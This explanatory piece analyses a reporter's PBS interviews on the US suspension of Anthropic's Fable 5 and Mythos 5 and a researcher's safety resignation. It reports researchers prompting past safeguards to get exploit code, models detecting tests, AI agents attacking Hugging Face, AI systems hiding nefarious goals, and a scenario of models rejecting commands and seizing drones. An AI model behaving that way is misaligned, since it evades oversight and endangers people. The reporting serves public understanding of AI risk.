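On PBS, Ramkumar moved quickly between things they had reported, opinions they were passing on and conclusions of their own:

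| | June 16 | September 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported facts | Officials acted because of a way around one model's safeguards | Coxon had left OpenAI for Anthropic a few months earlier |
| Other people's views | The government overreacted | AI could cause human extinction; companies exaggerate the danger for their own benefit |
| Ramkumar's judgments | Government will be "much more involved" in AI | The risks are becoming "undeniable"; a global slowdown "seems like a long shot" |

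### Why Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse. Only a small group of trusted partners got Mythos 5, for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either one. Fortune (2026) reported that the order applied even to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

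Ramkumar told PBS that this was the first known case of the government "essentially" telling a leading AI company that its models weren't safe for the public and had to be shut off. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order restricted only foreign nationals, and the company disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

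The practical result was the same, but the government had used its power over exports rather than banning a model at home. The presenter, Stephanie Sy, had given viewers the more precise version in her introduction. The claim that this was a first is better supported, since the law firm Greenberg Traurig also called it the first known use of export controls of this kind.

Ramkumar said officials were concerned that users could word their prompts to get around safeguards against "cyberattacks, bioweapons, and other bad things." He described the safeguards fairly, but a viewer might have concluded that someone had obtained help with a bioweapon. The Amazon researchers whose report alarmed the White House had only gotten Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

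Ramkumar acknowledged that few specifics were public. They also passed on the view of many cybersecurity experts that the government had overreacted, since other models could do much the same. (The transcript has "some more things," almost certainly a mishearing of "similar things.")

Anthropic's later tests supported the experts. Every model it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including several less capable than Fable 5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. It still trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. The government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the export controls on June 30. Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

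### The prediction about government involvement

Sy asked what the shutdown meant for government oversight of AI. Ramkumar's "bottom line" was that the government would be "much more involved," and that the hands-off approach of a few months earlier was "sort of gone." This was a fairly safe prediction, because two weeks before the interview Trump had signed an executive order giving national-security and cybersecurity officials a bigger role in examining models before release.

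More evidence came within weeks, when the government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. This helps answer a question Ramkumar had raised in June about whether the administration was going after Anthropic, with which it was already fighting over the Pentagon contract, or was worried about all the leading models. The worry evidently extended beyond Anthropic, although OpenAI received a request rather than an order like Anthropic's.

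Anthropic also promised the government early access to its most advanced future models and their safeguards so that officials could test them before release. Kahn wrote that the United States was running "essentially a licensing regime" for such models while denying it, and that officials seemed to be inventing the rules as they went.

So the government did get more involved, but it did not settle on a system. In their September story on Coxon, Ramkumar noted that there were still no federal AI regulations and that the administration favored a light touch. On PBS the next day, they described the administration as "a little bit more willing" to look at models before release, perhaps only on a voluntary basis. That is considerably weaker than "much more involved." The June interview took place four days after the shutdown, when the change in policy probably looked more complete than it was.

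### Coxon's resignation

Gizmodo noted that Coxon gave the Journal an exclusive before posting his statement on X. The Greek news outlet To Vima republished the Journal story, which ends with a contact line for Ramkumar alone, so Ramkumar was probably the only author. Ramkumar may also have written a later profile of Coxon, Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* (2026), but this is unconfirmed.

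Coxon, who was 27, specialized in the stage of training in which a new model learns from vast amounts of data. He told the Journal he had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. He found its efforts earnest but concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at a range of tasks, at least without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He thought competition would force companies to make trade-offs. He also thought it "kind of insane" that engineers discussed such powerful models on their laptops in San Francisco rather than in a desert bunker, as with the Manhattan Project.

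Ramkumar summarized this argument well on PBS but added that Coxon "wasn't knocking Anthropic." That is hard to reconcile with Coxon's post, which said of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly," according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

Ramkumar's description fits what Coxon told other reporters. Coxon told Mills (2026), in the Axios interview *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety. He also told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He was mainly concerned about what the race would do to even a careful company.

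The PBS host, Geoff Bennett, asked why this warning had drawn wide attention when so many others had not. Ramkumar first cited Coxon's decision to quit, then the severity of his claims and recent incidents of AI systems hacking companies. Fortune (2026) gives a reason to doubt that quitting made the difference. Jan Leike had resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 with a nearly identical post, which far fewer people saw. The hacks are a better explanation, because they had given the public something concrete to worry about.

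Ramkumar also said that Coxon "no longer has skin in the game," which was only partly right. Coxon had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested, but he still owned equity in OpenAI. Axios reported the OpenAI equity the same evening, shortly after PBS posted its interview. That equity does little to discredit Coxon, because it gave him a reason to keep quiet, since rules that slowed the whole industry would probably make it less valuable.

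### The extinction estimate

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), publicly backed Coxon. Ramkumar paraphrased Hubinger as saying, "We think there's a more than 10 percent chance" that AI makes humanity extinct within a decade.

Hubinger had been more careful, presenting the belief that extinction was possible as shared but the number as his own. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Within a few minutes of his estimate being attributed to his colleagues, Bennett attributed a figure of roughly 10% to Coxon, and Ramkumar did not correct him.

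Many AI researchers hold similar views. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote in a personal capacity that the company's more senior people were more worried. Nolan also cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5%, and at 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI. None of this is an official Anthropic estimate.

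Ramkumar told viewers that the researchers were "not saying it's a high probability necessarily." Whether 10% is high depends on the comparison. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) pointed out that inside an AI company the figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but almost nobody would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing.

Ramkumar left out Hubinger's admission that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one. The admission was arguably more informative than the percentage, since Hubinger knows the state of Anthropic's research much better than anyone can know the odds of extinction.

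### Recursive self-improvement and regulatory capture

Bennett asked Ramkumar to explain how AI could lead to extinction. They began with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems in a repeating cycle. Ramkumar described a model that can "improve by itself and train itself." That suggests one model rewriting itself, whereas the usual picture is a model that does the research needed to build its successor, which then does the same job better and faster. People might eventually be unable to understand or contain the process.

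In the worst case Ramkumar described, models learn to reject human commands, take control of things such as drone swarms or robots, and decide that they don't need humans to meet their objectives. The Journal story mentions AI refusing commands but not drones or robots, so he may have added those as illustrations for a television audience.

The explanation skips a step. A model that is good at building other models will not necessarily disobey anyone, and the danger comes if alignment fails along the way. Marks wrote that researchers so far have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior." Coxon told Axios that models can now detect when people are testing them, which makes good behavior in a test less reassuring. OpenAI and Anthropic hope more powerful models will help work out how to make their successors safe. Someone who shares that hope could expect recursive self-improvement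 and still think extinction very unlikely. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has argued for using AI this way, but he also called racing toward self-improvement risky and favored slowing down.

Bennett also asked about the suspicion that AI companies raise alarms to serve their own interests. Ramkumar attributed this view to David Sacks and his charge of regulatory capture, but summarized it as companies making these claims "to hype up their models and raise more money." Marketing and regulatory capture are separate accusations, since a company could exaggerate the danger to impress investors without wanting any regulation, or sincerely fear the danger while seeking rules that favor it.

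Ramkumar countered that Coxon had left and had nothing to gain from regulation. This argument works reasonably well for Coxon but not for Hubinger, who had supplied the extinction estimate and still worked at Anthropic. The company was weeks from a stock offering that could value it at $2 trillion, and some people took Hubinger's post for calculated fear marketing. That seems doubtful, since he told potential investors that Anthropic had no plan for its central safety problem.

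### Ramkumar's own judgments

Ramkumar called it "undeniable" that the risks were rising. Their main example was an attack on the AI company Hugging Face by "hundreds of models," which they immediately rephrased as "hundreds of A.I. agents." The second phrase is probably more accurate, because a single model can run many agents at once, and the Journal story describes models in some of the recent hacks working in "collaborative swarms of agents."

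The attack is strong evidence that AI has become more dangerous to computer systems, but much weaker evidence about extinction, which had taken up most of the interview. Ramkumar's phrase "the risks" could refer to either danger. He also makes judgments about AI risk in print. The Journal story goes about as far as he did on television, stating without attribution that the recent hacks "illustrated how AI systems can adopt nefarious goals" and try to conceal them.

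Ramkumar did make a political forecast in the interview that is not in the story. Coxon and others want the United States, China and other leading economies to agree on a coordinated slowdown if AI becomes too powerful. Ramkumar said this "seems like a long shot right now," pointing out that even the politicians calling for regulation that day disagreed about what it should be, and that a deal with China would be harder still. This forecast does not show whether Ramkumar thinks a slowdown is essential.

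In interviews in June, Ramkumar also mentioned talking to administration officials, members of both parties in Congress, researchers, and people in the industry who had been "fretting for weeks" about the change in policy. Written stories usually make clear who holds which opinion, but Ramkumar's spoken answers sometimes don't. For example, Ramkumar said that all these groups considered the latest models "no joke," and then, "They're capable of cyberattacks." The second remark could be the sources' view, Ramkumar's or both.

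Some of Ramkumar's explanations in interviews are not statements of their own opinion. In September, they said "the Trump administration has made a huge error here," but as an example of something that is "very easy to say," and added that it was much harder to agree on rules. They answered "one hundred percent" when Bennett said other researchers had backed Coxon, and again when he brought up the suspicion about motives. This seems to be a habit of speech rather than agreement with both sides.

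Ramkumar also said "doom-and-gloom" three times, a phrase that people who share Coxon's fears would probably avoid. Ramkumar clearly takes the danger from AI hacking seriously, but didn't give a personal estimate of the chance of extinction in either interview.
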